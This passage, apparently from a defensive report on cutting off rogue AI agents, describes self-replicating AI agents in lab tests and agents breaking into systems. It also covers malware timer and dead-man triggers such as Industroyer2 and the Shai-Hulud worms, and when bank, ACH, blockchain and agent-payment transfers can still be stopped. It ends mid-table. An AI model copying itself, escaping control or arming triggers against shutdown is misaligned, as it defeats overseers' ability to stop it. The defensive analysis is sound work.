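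Dividing a model among several boxes means each holds only part of it, so isolating one could stop all 15 unless another device took its place. Cutting a household's internet connection wouldn't stop them if they were all on the same home network.

### What an isolated copy loses and keeps

These experiments measured how copies start and spread, so the effect of isolation has to be inferred from what a copy contains. Suppose responders isolate a machine that holds a complete agent, cutting both its local network connections and its internet access.

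An isolated copy can no longer reach new targets or coordinate with other copies. Coordination helped a lot in the experiments. The Toronto worm relied on different copies retrying difficult machines. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and Scripps News reports that success rates rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. An isolated copy can still learn from its own mistakes, but it can't share what it learns with other copies.

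An isolated copy also stops receiving updates. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that had become public only after the worm's model finished training. When given published information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Once isolated, a copy can use only what its model learned in training and whatever is stored on the machine.

Losing access to money may matter least. A copy on a stolen machine has no bills, because the owner pays for the electricity. But a copy on a rented server, like the program in the invented case, can run only until the rental lapses.

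In Palisade's run across four machines, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so each had the whole task on its own machine. An isolated copy can continue any part of that task that doesn't need a connection, and it can still use its model to work out new steps.

An isolated copy also keeps the data on its machine and any control it has gained there. The effect of isolation therefore depends on what the machine is for. If the machine holds confidential files that the copy has not yet sent anywhere, isolation prevents a leak while it lasts. If the machine runs a company's main database, a copy with administrator access can still change or delete the records. On a machine that controls industrial equipment, such a copy can still operate the equipment. The machine also has to stay isolated until somebody has removed the copy, because the copy regains its lost abilities if the machine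 goes back online before then.

### How likely are such copies outside a test?

The researchers made their targets much easier to break into than most real ones. Each of Palisade's servers had a single simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also gave the agent the server's address. On the Toronto network, every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that the researchers had told Palisade's models to copy themselves and given them the tools, so the models did not decide to do it themselves.

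These objections are fair, and the success rates would surely be lower against well-defended companies. But agents have broken into real companies too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models got into other firms' systems by exploiting basic faults such as weak passwords. The models didn't copy themselves out in any of Anthropic's cases, and the company has not yet seen a full rogue replicator, according to Scripps News. Agents have copied models in tests, but none of these cases shows one doing so after breaking into a real system.

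An agent may not need to break into a server, because companies give agents access to servers to do their work. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model with 32 billion weights had direct access to the target machine and copied itself 70% of the time. For an agent with that kind of access, the defences around the server matter less than the limits on what the agent is allowed to install there.

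Suitable hardware is harder to find. Even the smaller Qwen models ran on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and few servers reachable from the internet have one. Air and colleagues think finding and getting into such servers is probably the main obstacle to copies spreading in the wild. They also note that renting one of these GPUs costs only $1 to $2 an hour. An agent with money could therefore rent one instead, which is a reason to cut off its payments before it does.

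Cheap devices are much easier to find but provide very little computing power. Anthropic considered a network the size of Kimwolf, which consists of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Such a network could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, using 15 devices for each copy. Tom's Hardware points out that, by Anthropic's estimate, these copies together would do the work of roughly 40 H100s, which are no longer the newest data-centre GPUs. Anthropic replies that a real worm could also use better devices and would not need a model on every one.

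Copies would also generate a lot of network traffic, which Tom's Hardware argues would make an outbreak very easy to detect. Devices would have to send each other models of several gigabytes, and the parts of a divided model would have to stay in contact. That seems right for a television box in a home. But large model transfers are routine at a company that works with AI, and Palisade's agents made them in several different ways, so there was no single pattern to look for.

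Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that a real AI botnet would more likely put a small program on each device than a complete copy of the AI, and have that program take instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, most infected devices would need a connection to a model on another machine, as LameHug does. Responders could then stop many of them from getting new instructions by finding and disconnecting the smaller number of machines that run the model.

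## Can a timer, or the cut itself, set off damage?

A program left on another machine may be set to act only when a condition is met. With a timer trigger, the condition is a date or time, which arrives regardless of the cut. With a dead-man trigger, the condition is a loss of contact or access, which the cut itself can cause.

The cases below involve hackers and one employee who sabotaged his company. They are relevant to AI because the victims took, or were about to take, the steps people would take against an AI agent, such as disconnecting a computer, disabling an account or revoking a key.

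### How the two triggers work

A timer trigger compares the machine's clock with a stored date and acts once the date has passed. In the invented case, the program that posted stolen files at midnight had such a trigger.

A dead-man trigger repeatedly checks that something is still present and acts when it is gone. The name comes from a safety device on trains that applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. Data-centre software uses the same logic to keep services running, restarting a program on another server when the first stops responding. If an AI agent runs on such a system, cutting off its server may cause the system to restart the agent on another one, even though nobody intended harm.

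Some dead-man triggers act when a service doesn't answer at all, while others act only when it answers but rejects the login. Disconnecting a machine causes the first condition, and revoking its key causes the second the next time the machine tries to use it. Responders can therefore set off a trigger with one kind of cut but not the other.

### Timers that people found early

In April 2022, hackers tried to cause a blackout in Ukraine with a program called Industroyer2. ESET, a Slovak security company that helped the energy provider respond, reconstructed the schedule in *Industroyer2* (2022). At 15:02 UTC on April 8, an attacker scheduled the program to run at 16:10. A second scheduled task would wipe the same computer at 16:20, probably to remove traces of the attack.

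The program already contained the network addresses of eight devices and the settings to communicate with them. It needed nothing more from the attacker during those 68 minutes, so cutting the attacker's connection would not have stopped it. Disconnecting the control computer from the substations would have stopped it, because the program had to reach their equipment to cut the power.

The attackers also released a worm that spread disk-wiping programs among the provider's Linux and Solaris computers. The worm scheduled the wiping for 17:58 by each computer's own clock. If their clocks agreed, the computers could all start wiping at the same moment without contacting each other or the attackers. A computer set to UTC instead of Ukrainian time would have started three hours late.

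It is unclear whether defenders found Industroyer2's timer in time, though people often say they did. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023), which draws on public sources, concludes that defenders stopped the attack before it could cause a blackout for more than two million people, and that they probably noticed it just before the program would have sent its commands. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider* reports that Ukrainian officials said defenders had prevented outages, but that, according to leaked government documents, the hackers had temporarily shut down nine substations.

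Even a late discovery was useful. Within twelve hours, the responders had preliminary findings and a list of technical traces that other organisations could use to look for the same attack. Staff might have found the attack much earlier. The attackers had been in the network for at least 51 days, and Idaho National Laboratory counts 122 signs from that period that staff had a relatively good chance of noticing.

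Defenders had far more time to deal with a set of malicious packages on NuGet, a public registry of components for Microsoft's .NET software. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages published in 2023 and 2024. Most of their code worked as advertised, but several were set to become harmful on a fixed date, one on August 8, 2027, and others on November 29, 2028. From then on, every database query has about a one in five chance of crashing the program that uses the package. A program making 100 queries a minute would last about three seconds on average.

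Pandya, who works for the security company Socket, reported the packages in November 2025, 21 months before the first of those dates. That gave firms time to search their software for the nine packages and replace them without an emergency cut. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that the packages are no longer on the registry. Removing them prevents new downloads but doesn't affect copies already built into firms' software. People had downloaded the packages 9,488 times, and as of October 2026 the first date is still ten months away. Pandya says that by then, the developers who installed them may have moved to other jobs, and the crashes will look like random faults.

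One of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, can do damage as soon as it is installed. It was written for software that controls industrial equipment, and it can crash that software until June 2028. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also makes about 80% of certain commands to the equipment fail without an error message. For a factory already using it, the discovery came too late to prevent all damage but could help staff stop further damage.

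### Triggers that fire when access ends

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, wrote code that would lock everyone else out if his own account was no longer active in the company's user directory. According to the US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, which draws on court documents and trial evidence, the code activated automatically on September 9, 2019, when the company placed Lu on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. It affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and he received a four-year prison sentence that August.

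The company had done what employers normally do when they no longer trust an employee, and what staff would probably do first with an AI agent. The company didn't know about the code, so the code couldn't deter it. The code and Lu's other sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that appeared in November 2025, depended on two outside services. It spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, stole developers' credentials, and posted them on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, with a combined total of more than 20 million downloads a week.

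GitLab (2025), which competes with GitHub in code hosting, found that the worm destroys the user's files if it loses access to both GitHub and npm. GitLab warned that if GitHub deleted the worm's pages in bulk, or npm revoked the stolen credentials, thousands of infected machines might destroy their data at the same time.

That may overstate the danger to machines infected earlier. GitLab describes continuous monitoring, but in the code that GitLab and Datadog Security Labs published, the worm makes a check while it runs. It first looks for working GitHub access on the machine and, if it finds none, searches GitHub for credentials stolen from other victims. It deletes the user's files only if that search also fails and it has no npm credential to use. On this reading, a mass deletion on GitHub would mainly endanger machines where the worm ran afterwards, because they could no longer use another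 victim's credentials. Neither analysis reports that the worm wiped a machine.

In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP released a new version in a campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. In this version, the damage depended on a single stolen GitHub token, a digital key to the victim's account. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, a background program tried the token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected it, the program deleted the user's home directory, which holds most personal files. The program shut itself down after 24 hours.

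Two other analyses of the code, Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) and Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, confirm the 60-second check and the deletion. Security teams normally revoke a stolen token as soon as they learn of the theft. Doing so here while the background program was running would have wiped the victim's files within about a minute.

Another version appeared in August 2026 in two widely used families of npm packages, keyv and cacheable. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that this version also checks a stolen token every minute, but the attackers can change what it does when the token is refused. It might destroy data, reinstall the worm or do nothing, and a defender can't know which in advance.

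Marinho, writing for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, considers it safe to disconnect the infected machine. GitHub can't refuse the token while the machine is offline, so the trigger doesn't fire. Disconnecting might have been dangerous with Shai-Hulud 2.0, because an offline machine without an npm credential could meet the condition for deleting files.

### Why blocking an address kept WannaCry active

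WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world in May 2017. On each machine, it first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it stopped; otherwise it encrypted the machine's files and spread to others.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, and from then on the worm stopped on any newly infected machine that could reach it. Files it had already encrypted stayed encrypted. Security teams often block addresses that malware contacts, but blocking this one prevented the response that stopped the worm, so it kept running.

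Like some dead-man triggers, WannaCry did damage when it received no answer. A dead-man trigger normally receives its signal and does nothing, so a cut causes the damage. WannaCry received no answer from the time the attackers released it, so it did damage everywhere until somebody supplied one. In both cases, blocking the connection leads to damage. Semgrep found no comparable way to stop Mini Shai-Hulud, because infected machines accept a new server address only if the attackers have signed it.

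### Choosing what to cut first

A defender who suspects a trigger can cut everything at once, isolate and copy the machines first, or maintain the expected signal. The effect of each choice depends on the trigger.

| What the program checks | Disconnecting its machine | Revoking the credential | Keeping the signal alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date (Industroyer2, most of the NuGet packages) | It still fires, but can't reach other machines | No effect | No effect |
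| Access to two services (Shai-Hulud 2.0) | May set it off | May set it off | Avoids the damage, but the worm can spread |
| A stolen token (the May and August 2026 versions) | Doesn't set it off while the machine is offline | Sets it off if the machine is online | Avoids the damage, but attackers can use the token |
| A web address (WannaCry) | It encrypts that machine, but can't spread | No effect | Stops it |

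Cutting at once makes sense when the harm is growing quickly. Unit 42 describes a worm attack on May 19, 2026, in which one compromised npm account led to 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. A firm that leaves a compromised token active to save the files on one laptop may pass the worm on to many other companies. If the laptop has a recent backup, the firm should probably accept losing those files.

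When the trigger depends on a refusal, it is usually better to isolate the machine before revoking the tokens. Marinho recommends disconnecting the machine but leaving it switched on, copying the evidence, removing the monitoring program, and only then revoking the tokens. Switching the machine off would erase its working memory and might only postpone the problem, since the monitoring program is set up to persist as a background service.

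This order leaves the stolen token active while responders work, and the attackers may already have a copy of it. In principle, the firm could revoke the token as soon as the machine is offline, because the monitoring program can't detect the revocation without a connection. But the firm would have to be sure it had isolated every machine that was checking that token, and clean each one before reconnecting it, which leaves more room for a mistake than Marinho's slower order.

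Keeping the signal alive gives defenders more time but leaves the attackers some access. Defenders can sometimes limit this by supplying the signal without the access that normally comes with it. If Lu's employer had known what his code checked, it might have left his account active in the directory but revoked the account's access to everything else. Waiting can also be enough, since the monitoring programs in both 2026 versions shut down after 24 hours. But waiting gives the attackers another day with the token, and the August version deletes evidence when it shuts down.

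A rough calculation can help a firm choose between cutting at once and copying its computers first. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a cut would wipe 20 computers, and that each would cost $5,000 to replace and restore. Cutting at once then has an expected cost of 10% of $100,000, or $10,000. Copying the computers first would avoid that loss but take four hours. If the theft under way costs the firm $1,000 an hour, waiting costs $4,000 and is the better choice. If it costs $5,000 an hour, waiting costs $20,000 and cutting at once is better. The two options cost the same at $2,500 an hour.

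Nobody will have exact figures in an emergency, but even rough ones are useful. They also show the value of good backups, which reduce the harm a wipe would do and so make it easier to cut quickly. If a timer will set off the damage, leaving the channel open doesn't prevent it, so the firm would need another reason to wait.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how one software company handled the May 2026 attack. The company first messaged all its engineers, telling them not to revoke tokens or stop programs on their own machines. Then it used its device-management system to scan every machine at once for traces of the worm. It found none, but if it had, it would have isolated the affected machines and copied their disks before replacing credentials.

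Semgrep instead advises stopping the monitoring program first and then replacing the credentials. This fits analysts' finding that the code starts the deletion when a token is refused, not when the program is stopped. Infinum's stricter rule is safer when responders don't yet know which version they have, or whether a second program is monitoring the first.

### When the threat of damage protects an attacker

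A dead-man trigger can protect an attacker by making people afraid to cut the attacker off. This works only if the person who controls the cut knows about the trigger, believes it works, and cares about what it would destroy. Lu's employer did not know about his trigger, so his code did damage without protecting him.

TeamPCP did try to announce its threat. When the worm posted stolen data on GitHub, it could attach a message warning that revoking the token would wipe the owner's computer. But according to Semgrep, the worm posted data there only if its other routes failed, and added the warning only for victims who didn't belong to a GitHub organisation. Semgrep found two examples, both probably the attackers' own tests. Most victims would therefore have learned of the threat from security companies, if at all.

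Those companies' warnings did delay cuts. Infinum told its engineers not to revoke tokens, though none of its machines turned out to have the worm. A false threat could therefore give an attacker some protection, at least until defenders can check it. But the details that make a threat believable also help defenders remove it. Once analysts had published the monitoring program's name and behaviour, firms could find and stop it before revoking anything.

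GitLab saw Shai-Hulud 2.0 as a step towards attackers using the threat of collateral damage as their main defence. The threat was aimed less at individual victims than at GitHub and npm, which could not have shut the worm down without risking other people's files. But npm could still remove infected packages, because doing so did not cut off the machines that already had the worm. It had removed most of the packages by the time Datadog Security Labs published its analysis.

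Ordinary events can also set off a dead-man trigger. An administrator tidying up old accounts might have disabled Lu's by mistake. A stolen token can expire, or a developer who doesn't know about the theft may replace it on schedule. With Shai-Hulud 2.0, a GitHub outage might have triggered the damage on a machine that had no npm credential.

Frequent checks make accidents more likely if a trigger acts on silence. A program that checks every minute makes 1,440 checks in a day. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for some innocent reason, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure that day is

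1 − 0.999^1440 ≈ 76%

Real outages tend to cause several failures in a row, so the true figure is lower for the same overall failure rate. The 2026 versions avoid most of these accidents because they act only when GitHub rejects the token.

The risk of accidents also weakens the threat, because people have a reason to delay a cut only if delaying keeps their files safe. If an outage could wipe the machine tomorrow anyway, they have more reason to isolate it and copy its disk today.

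### Has an AI system set a trigger like this?

No AI system in the incidents and experiments described so far set a timer or a dead-man trigger to cause damage without being told to. The closest example is OpenAI's agents replacing a software image with their own. Their image would have run when a test machine made its next routine request, not at a set date or after a loss of contact.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because people have little reason to look for a trigger that hasn't fired. The NuGet packages were on a public registry for at least ten months before Socket reported them. An agent also wouldn't have to invent the technique, because somebody published the full code of Mini Shai-Hulud on GitHub on May 12, 2026. The code was later taken down, but Unit 42 reports that a June attack on at least 32 Red Hat packages used malware derived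 from it.

An AI agent could also install a trigger by accident. Semgrep and Marinho both describe infected project folders that run the worm when someone opens them in certain programming tools, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Marinho warns that an AI agent can infect its machine by opening such a folder to inspect it. If staff later became alarmed about the agent and revoked its GitHub token, they could set off a trigger that neither they nor the agent's developer knew was there. With the 2026 versions of the worm, staff could avoid this by disconnecting the agent's machine and searching it for a monitoring program before revoking the token.

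## Which payments can still be stopped or recovered?

A payment scheduled at a bank works much like a timer trigger, except that a person can phone the bank, which has rules for cancelling payments. The bank's options depend on how far the payment has got.

A bank payment goes through four stages. The customer, or an AI agent using the customer's login, tells the bank whom to pay, how much and when. The bank then authorises the payment by checking that the instruction is genuine and the account can cover it. During clearing, the banks involved exchange the details and work out what they owe each other. At settlement, money moves between the banks' own accounts.

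| Stage | Who can stop the payment |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer, by cancelling, or the bank, by refusing |
| Authorisation | The customer or the bank, until the bank sends the payment on |
| Clearing | The customer's bank, if the payment rail's rules let it withdraw the payment, and sometimes the recipient's bank |
| Settlement | Nobody, once the payment is final, though the recipient may agree to send the money back |

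The agent takes part only in the instruction stage, so cutting it off afterwards does not affect the other three. A wire can go through all four stages in minutes. A batch payment often takes a day, and a scheduled payment may wait at the bank for weeks.

### Wires and scheduled transfers in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted, covers wires and most other payments that businesses send from their accounts. A customer's right to cancel a payment order ends when their bank accepts it by carrying it out, which normally means sending its own order to the next bank. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, lets the customer cancel by phone, electronically or in writing, as long as the bank has enough time to act on the message before it accepts the order.

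Once a bank has accepted a payment order, the customer can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a payment-system rule allows it, and the bank must also cancel the order it sent on. If the recipient's bank has accepted that order, it can be cancelled only if the payment was unauthorised, or if the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid too much or paid somebody who had no right to the money. A firm might argue that its AI agent acted without authority, but the bank can reply that the order came with a valid login. The customer ordinarily has to cover the bank's losses and legal fees from a cancellation attempt, even if the attempt fails.

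Wires are especially hard to stop. When an order arrives over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, the recipient's bank receives final payment in its Federal Reserve account at the same moment. The bank therefore accepts the order automatically and has no chance to refuse it, according to the official comments on Article 4A, published by the D.C. Council. The sender can then ask for the money back or make a legal claim against the recipient, who may be able to keep the money if they received it in good faith for a real debt.

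Scheduled payments leave more time to stop them. *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-401*, published by Public.Law, lets the sender choose the payment date. The bank stores the amount, recipient and date, and its software makes the payment on that date without contacting whoever entered the order. Under Article 4A, a customer's death doesn't revoke an order unless the bank learns of the death in time to act. Switching off an AI agent, which isn't the bank's customer, doesn't revoke the order either.

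If the payer and the recipient use the same bank, the bank lowers one balance and raises the other on its own books, so the payment doesn't need an outside network.

The official comments give an example of how long the right to cancel can last. On April 1, a customer tells Bank A to make a payment on April 15, but Bank A mistakenly pays at once. On April 3, the customer realises it didn't owe the money. The customer can still cancel the payment, because Bank A could not legally accept the order until April 15 or shortly before. Bank A has to recover the money from the recipient.

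A cancellation can come too late even if it is sent before the payment date. According to FindLaw's *Time Payment Order is Received*, a bank may treat a message received after its daily cut-off time as if it had arrived the next business morning. A treasurer at the invented manufacturer who cancelled the Friday transfer on Thursday evening might therefore be too late. Under the New York State Senate's text on acceptance, a recipient's bank can also accept a payment just by notifying the recipient that the money has arrived.

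The cancellation must also pass any identity check the firm and the bank have agreed on, unless the bank waives it. Before revoking every login to the account, staff should make sure somebody can still pass that check.

A cruder option is to empty the account. A bank doesn't have to make a payment that the customer's account can't cover, and an order it hasn't accepted lapses at the end of the fifth business day after its payment or execution date. But the firm's other payments would fail too, and the bank might lend the firm the money and pay anyway.

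### Batches and direct debits

US companies make many of their routine payments, such as wages and bills, through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that handles payments in batches. A company's bank can remove a payment from a batch until it sends the batch to the network's operator. After that, the company generally has no right to recall the payment, even if it hasn't settled. Its bank can send a reversal, which is a second payment in the opposite direction, or ask the recipient's bank to return the money.

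Nacha, which writes the ACH network's rules, allows reversals only for certain errors. Its *Reversals and Enforcement* lists duplicate payments, wrong recipients, wrong amounts, some wrong dates and certain wage payments to departing employees. If an agent accidentally pays a supplier twice, the firm can reverse the duplicate, but it cannot reverse a purchase it later regrets if the agent paid the intended amount to the intended account.

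A reversal of an ACH payment must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. That bank can return an improper reversal. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), it also has no obligation to process a proper one and may return it because the account balance is too low. A thief who empties the account quickly can therefore keep the money.

A return request is more flexible. According to Nacha, the sender's bank can make one for any reason if it promises to cover the recipient's bank's losses from complying, but the recipient's bank can still refuse. Since April 1, 2025 (Nacha, *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024*, 2024), the recipient's bank has had to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days, or about two weeks. A dishonest recipient can move the money elsewhere much sooner than that.

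With a direct debit, the company receiving the money starts each payment. If an agent signs its user up for a subscription, the company can collect every month without hearing from the agent again. Under eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*, a US consumer can stop such a payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, says the bank must honour a stop order given by phone. The bank may require written confirmation within 14 days, and the order lapses if none arrives.

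This right belongs to consumers. A business has to rely on its agreement with its bank and on the network's rules.

### When a payment becomes final in the European Union

EU law protects settlement finality so that one bank's failure doesn't undo payments that other banks have already relied on. *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), usually called the Settlement Finality Directive, requires each payment system it covers to set its own point of finality, which binds participating banks and everyone else. Orders that enter the system before a bank's insolvency proceedings begin remain binding.

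The directive doesn't prevent the sender from claiming the money back after fraud or a technical error. The original transfer stands, and the recipient has to return the money in a new transfer.

Customers usually have to act before their payment enters such a system. Under separate EU rules on payment services, they can generally withdraw a scheduled payment until the end of the business day before it is due. They have no realistic chance to cancel an instant payment in euros, because the money must arrive within ten seconds.

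The exact moment a payment becomes final also varies between countries. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) identifies this as a particular problem for settlements that cross borders and involve several systems. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

### Why closing the whole rail can backfire

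If a bank can't find a suspicious payment in time, closing the payment rail that carries it can still hold the payment back if it has not settled. But this also holds back everyone else's payments, and Fedwire alone moves more than $4 trillion on an average business day.

Closing a payment network also blocks reversals and refunds sent through it. An ACH reversal must go through ACH, so the five-banking-day deadline for sending one could pass while the network is closed, unless the closure also suspended the deadline. If the wire network were closed, a recipient willing to refund a wire would have to wait or find another route.

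Closing a payment rail doesn't cancel any payments. Those waiting in a queue may go through when the rail reopens, so somebody still has to identify the harmful ones and remove them. The closure wouldn't even delay a transfer between two accounts at the same bank.

A bank can avoid most of these problems by blocking outgoing payments from one customer's account while still accepting incoming ones, but only if it acts before the payments leave.

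### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 shows how much the chance of stopping or recovering a payment depends on the stage it has reached. Hackers got into Bangladesh Bank's computers and sent 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept its dollars. The orders came through the usual banking message network with valid credentials.

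| What happened to the money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| The New York Fed didn't carry out 30 of the orders | $850 million |
| A transfer to Sri Lanka was stopped on the way and returned | $20 million |
| Four transfers reached accounts in the Philippines | $81 million |
| Amount recovered from the Philippines by the end of 2016 | $15 million |

The Sri Lankan transfer failed partly because the hackers misspelled the recipient's name, which led a bank along the route to ask questions. The four Philippine transfers reached accounts at a branch in Manila.

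The hackers timed the orders for a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and had disabled the printer that would have alerted staff. By the time Bangladesh Bank understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York. Its requests to freeze the money reached Manila on a public holiday, and the branch let most of it leave the accounts the next day. Much of it then went through casinos, where investigators lost track of it.

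Banks stopped or returned about 91% of the money ordered before it reached the thieves' accounts. By the end of the year, Bangladesh Bank had recovered less than a fifth of the $81 million that did reach them. This is only one case, and some of the payments were stopped more by luck than by good controls. The Fed looked more closely at the orders partly because the Manila branch's address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a company on a sanctions list.

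### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trades can become binding before any money moves. This happened to Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, on August 1, 2012. A technician had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old program, which the new settings accidentally activated. The program kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

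In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff removed the new software from the seven working servers to fix the problem, but this activated the old program there too.

When Knight stopped the program, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Closing these positions brought its loss to more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

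US stock trades took three business days to settle at the time, so Knight noticed the problem well before its trades settled. But the trades had become binding on both sides as soon as they were made. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Trades in other stocks stood because their prices were close enough to normal. If an AI agent trades on an exchange, its firm may therefore have little chance of cancelling the trades, even before they settle.

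### Payments on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. There is usually no bank that can cancel a payment, and what people can stop depends on where the coins are.

A sender can delay a Bitcoin payment by signing a transaction that the network will not accept before a certain date. The coins stay in the sender's wallet until then, so anyone with the wallet's key can cancel the payment by moving the coins somewhere else first. If an AI agent made such a payment, the firm could stop it without finding the recipient, but it would need a copy of the key.

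The agent could instead move the coins out of the wallet and into a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that releases them on the chosen date. If the contract includes a way to cancel, whoever has the right key can use it. If it doesn't, and nobody can change the program, its original rules apply for as long as the blockchain runs.

A smart contract on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such programs, doesn't pay out by itself. Somebody has to send a transaction that triggers the payment. The recipient has an obvious reason to send one, so cutting off the agent rarely stops the payment. It would if the contract accepted that transaction only from the agent and nobody else had the agent's key, though the coins might then remain stuck in the contract.

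The companies that issue USDC and USDT, the two largest stablecoins, which aim to keep the value of a dollar, can block an address from moving those coins. They can therefore freeze the coins even when they are held by a contract that nobody can change. Ether, Ethereum's own currency, has no issuer with that power.

It can also be unclear when a blockchain payment becomes legally final. The European Commission notes that the EU's finality rules were written with traditional bank accounts in mind and may not clearly cover blockchain transfers.

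### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that makes payments hard to trace. Users deposit coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. In 2020, its developers gave up their power to change or shut down the main contracts.

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned the service, accusing it of helping North Korean hackers launder stolen money. The website went offline, GitHub removed the code, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked requests to the contracts. The issuer of USDC froze the USDC held at the listed addresses. Two days after the sanctions, Dutch authorities arrested one of the developers.

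Tornado Cash's contracts kept working, and people could still reach them through copies of the website or by connecting to Ethereum directly. Use fell sharply but didn't stop. Many of the operators who add transactions to Ethereum began to leave out those involving Tornado Cash, but others still included them, so users mostly faced delays.

A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning smart contracts that nobody could change, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

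The sanctions deterred many people by making the service legally dangerous and less convenient to use, but they might not deter an AI agent. Once an agent has put money in a contract like these, the recipient needs only one working route to collect it.

Blockchains with few operators are easier to stop. In October 2022, a hacker created about $570 million of coins on BNB Chain, which relies on a few dozen operators. The operators agreed to halt the chain, and most of the coins never left it. Ethereum has far too many independent operators to coordinate a halt quickly.

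### Signed permissions for AI shoppers

Several companies now offer payment systems for AI agents. These systems limit what an agent can spend, even if it misbehaves. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is continuing work on it.

AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed permissions to buy or pay for something. A user who is present signs a mandate for the exact purchase. A user who wants the agent to shop alone signs an open mandate with limits, such as up to $200 for a certain pair of shoes from one shop, and the agent signs a closed mandate for the purchase when it finds them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software, rather than a language model, to check that the purchase fits the limits.

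AP2's specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably finish its task. The sample mandates in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last one hour, so if people cut off an agent but missed a copy of it, the copy would have at most an hour to use one. But the documentation also includes a permission for 12 monthly payments, which would have to last most of a year. A mandate can also limit the total budget, though an agent with a $1,000 budget could still spend whatever remained.

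A long mandate makes revocation more important. AP2's main specification doesn't set out a way to withdraw a mandate early, and it leaves the general rules for checking mandates to a companion document. Deleting the agent's copy isn't enough if another copy exists. Somebody has to tell the companies that check it:

- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before releasing the means to pay. If it learns of the revocation in time, it can refuse.
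- The merchant checks the mandate for the purchase and can refuse the order or hold the goods.
- The merchant's payment processor needs to know if the credential provider has already released the means to pay.
- The card network may also check the payment mandate.

AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it learns that its previous attempt failed. A misbehaving agent might ignore that rule, so the companies checking the mandate need to count its uses. A payment mandate can also set a future date for the payment. If the agent has already submitted such a mandate, cutting off the agent doesn't stop the payment, just as it wouldn't stop a transfer already scheduled at a bank.

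In competing systems, a revocation has to reach fewer places. Stripe, a payment company, issues tokens that let an agent pay one seller up to a set amount before a set time. Stripe also processes the charges, so it can reject further charges as soon as a token is revoked. Visa and Mastercard give agents substitute card numbers, which the card network can disable for every shop at once. Revoking a token or disabling a card number doesn't refund a purchase that has already gone through.

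x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets agents pay in stablecoins. With USDC, an agent can sign a permission that the seller uses to collect the money. Until the seller does so, the owner of the wallet can cancel by sending a signed message to the coin's contract. Telling the seller is not enough, because the contract would still accept the permission.

Mandates also leave a record for disputes, which helps a user whose agent exceeded its limits. If the agent made a foolish purchase within those limits, the record may hurt the user's case, because the merchant can show that the user signed the permission.

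### Following $1,000,000

Suppose a firm discovers at noon on Monday that its AI agent has tried to send $1,000,000. A wire of $400,000 settled that morning. Another $250,000 is in an ACH batch that the bank will send to the network at 5 p.m. for settlement on Tuesday. The bank will transfer $150,000 to another of its customers on Wednesday. The last $200,000, in USDC, is in an Ethereum contract that has no cancel function and will let the recipient collect the money in ten days.

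| Where the money is | Stopped by cutting the agent's access | Stopped by the bank's cancellation | Stopped by closing the rail |
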